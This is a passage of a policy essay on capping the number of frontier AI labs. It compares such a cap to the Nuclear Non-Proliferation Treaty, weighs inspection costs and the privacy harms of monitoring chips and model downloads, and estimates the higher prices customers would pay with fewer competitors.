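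The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that such a limit can largely hold. It recognises five countries with nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons since then, and Israel almost certainly has them, so the number has risen to nine in more than half a century, far more slowly than many governments feared in the 1960s. But a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few civilian businesses handle, whereas AI chips are an ordinary commercial product and a finished model can be copied in minutes. The treaty also gave the existing nuclear states a permanent privilege that others resent, and South Korea or India could object to an AI agreement for the same reason.

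Inspection might be affordable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has a regular budget of roughly €400 million a year, about 1% of what Anthropic alone now spends on compute and infrastructure. The greater harm would be to privacy and freedom. To block every route into the field, governments would have to know who rents large numbers of chips and why, restrict where researchers may work, monitor customers for signs of distillation, and control which foreign models people may download. Officials could use the same records to track political opponents or learn trade secrets.

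Buyers would also lose some of the benefit of competition. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that the first company can charge a premium for a short time, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If a smaller field slowed the early fall from 66% to 32% a quarter, customers would pay about 16 times as much after a year:

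$$\left(\frac{1-0.32}{1-0.66}\right)^4=16$$

This is close to a worst case, because three labs would still compete and their technology would still improve. A single lab would have much less reason to pass the savings on.
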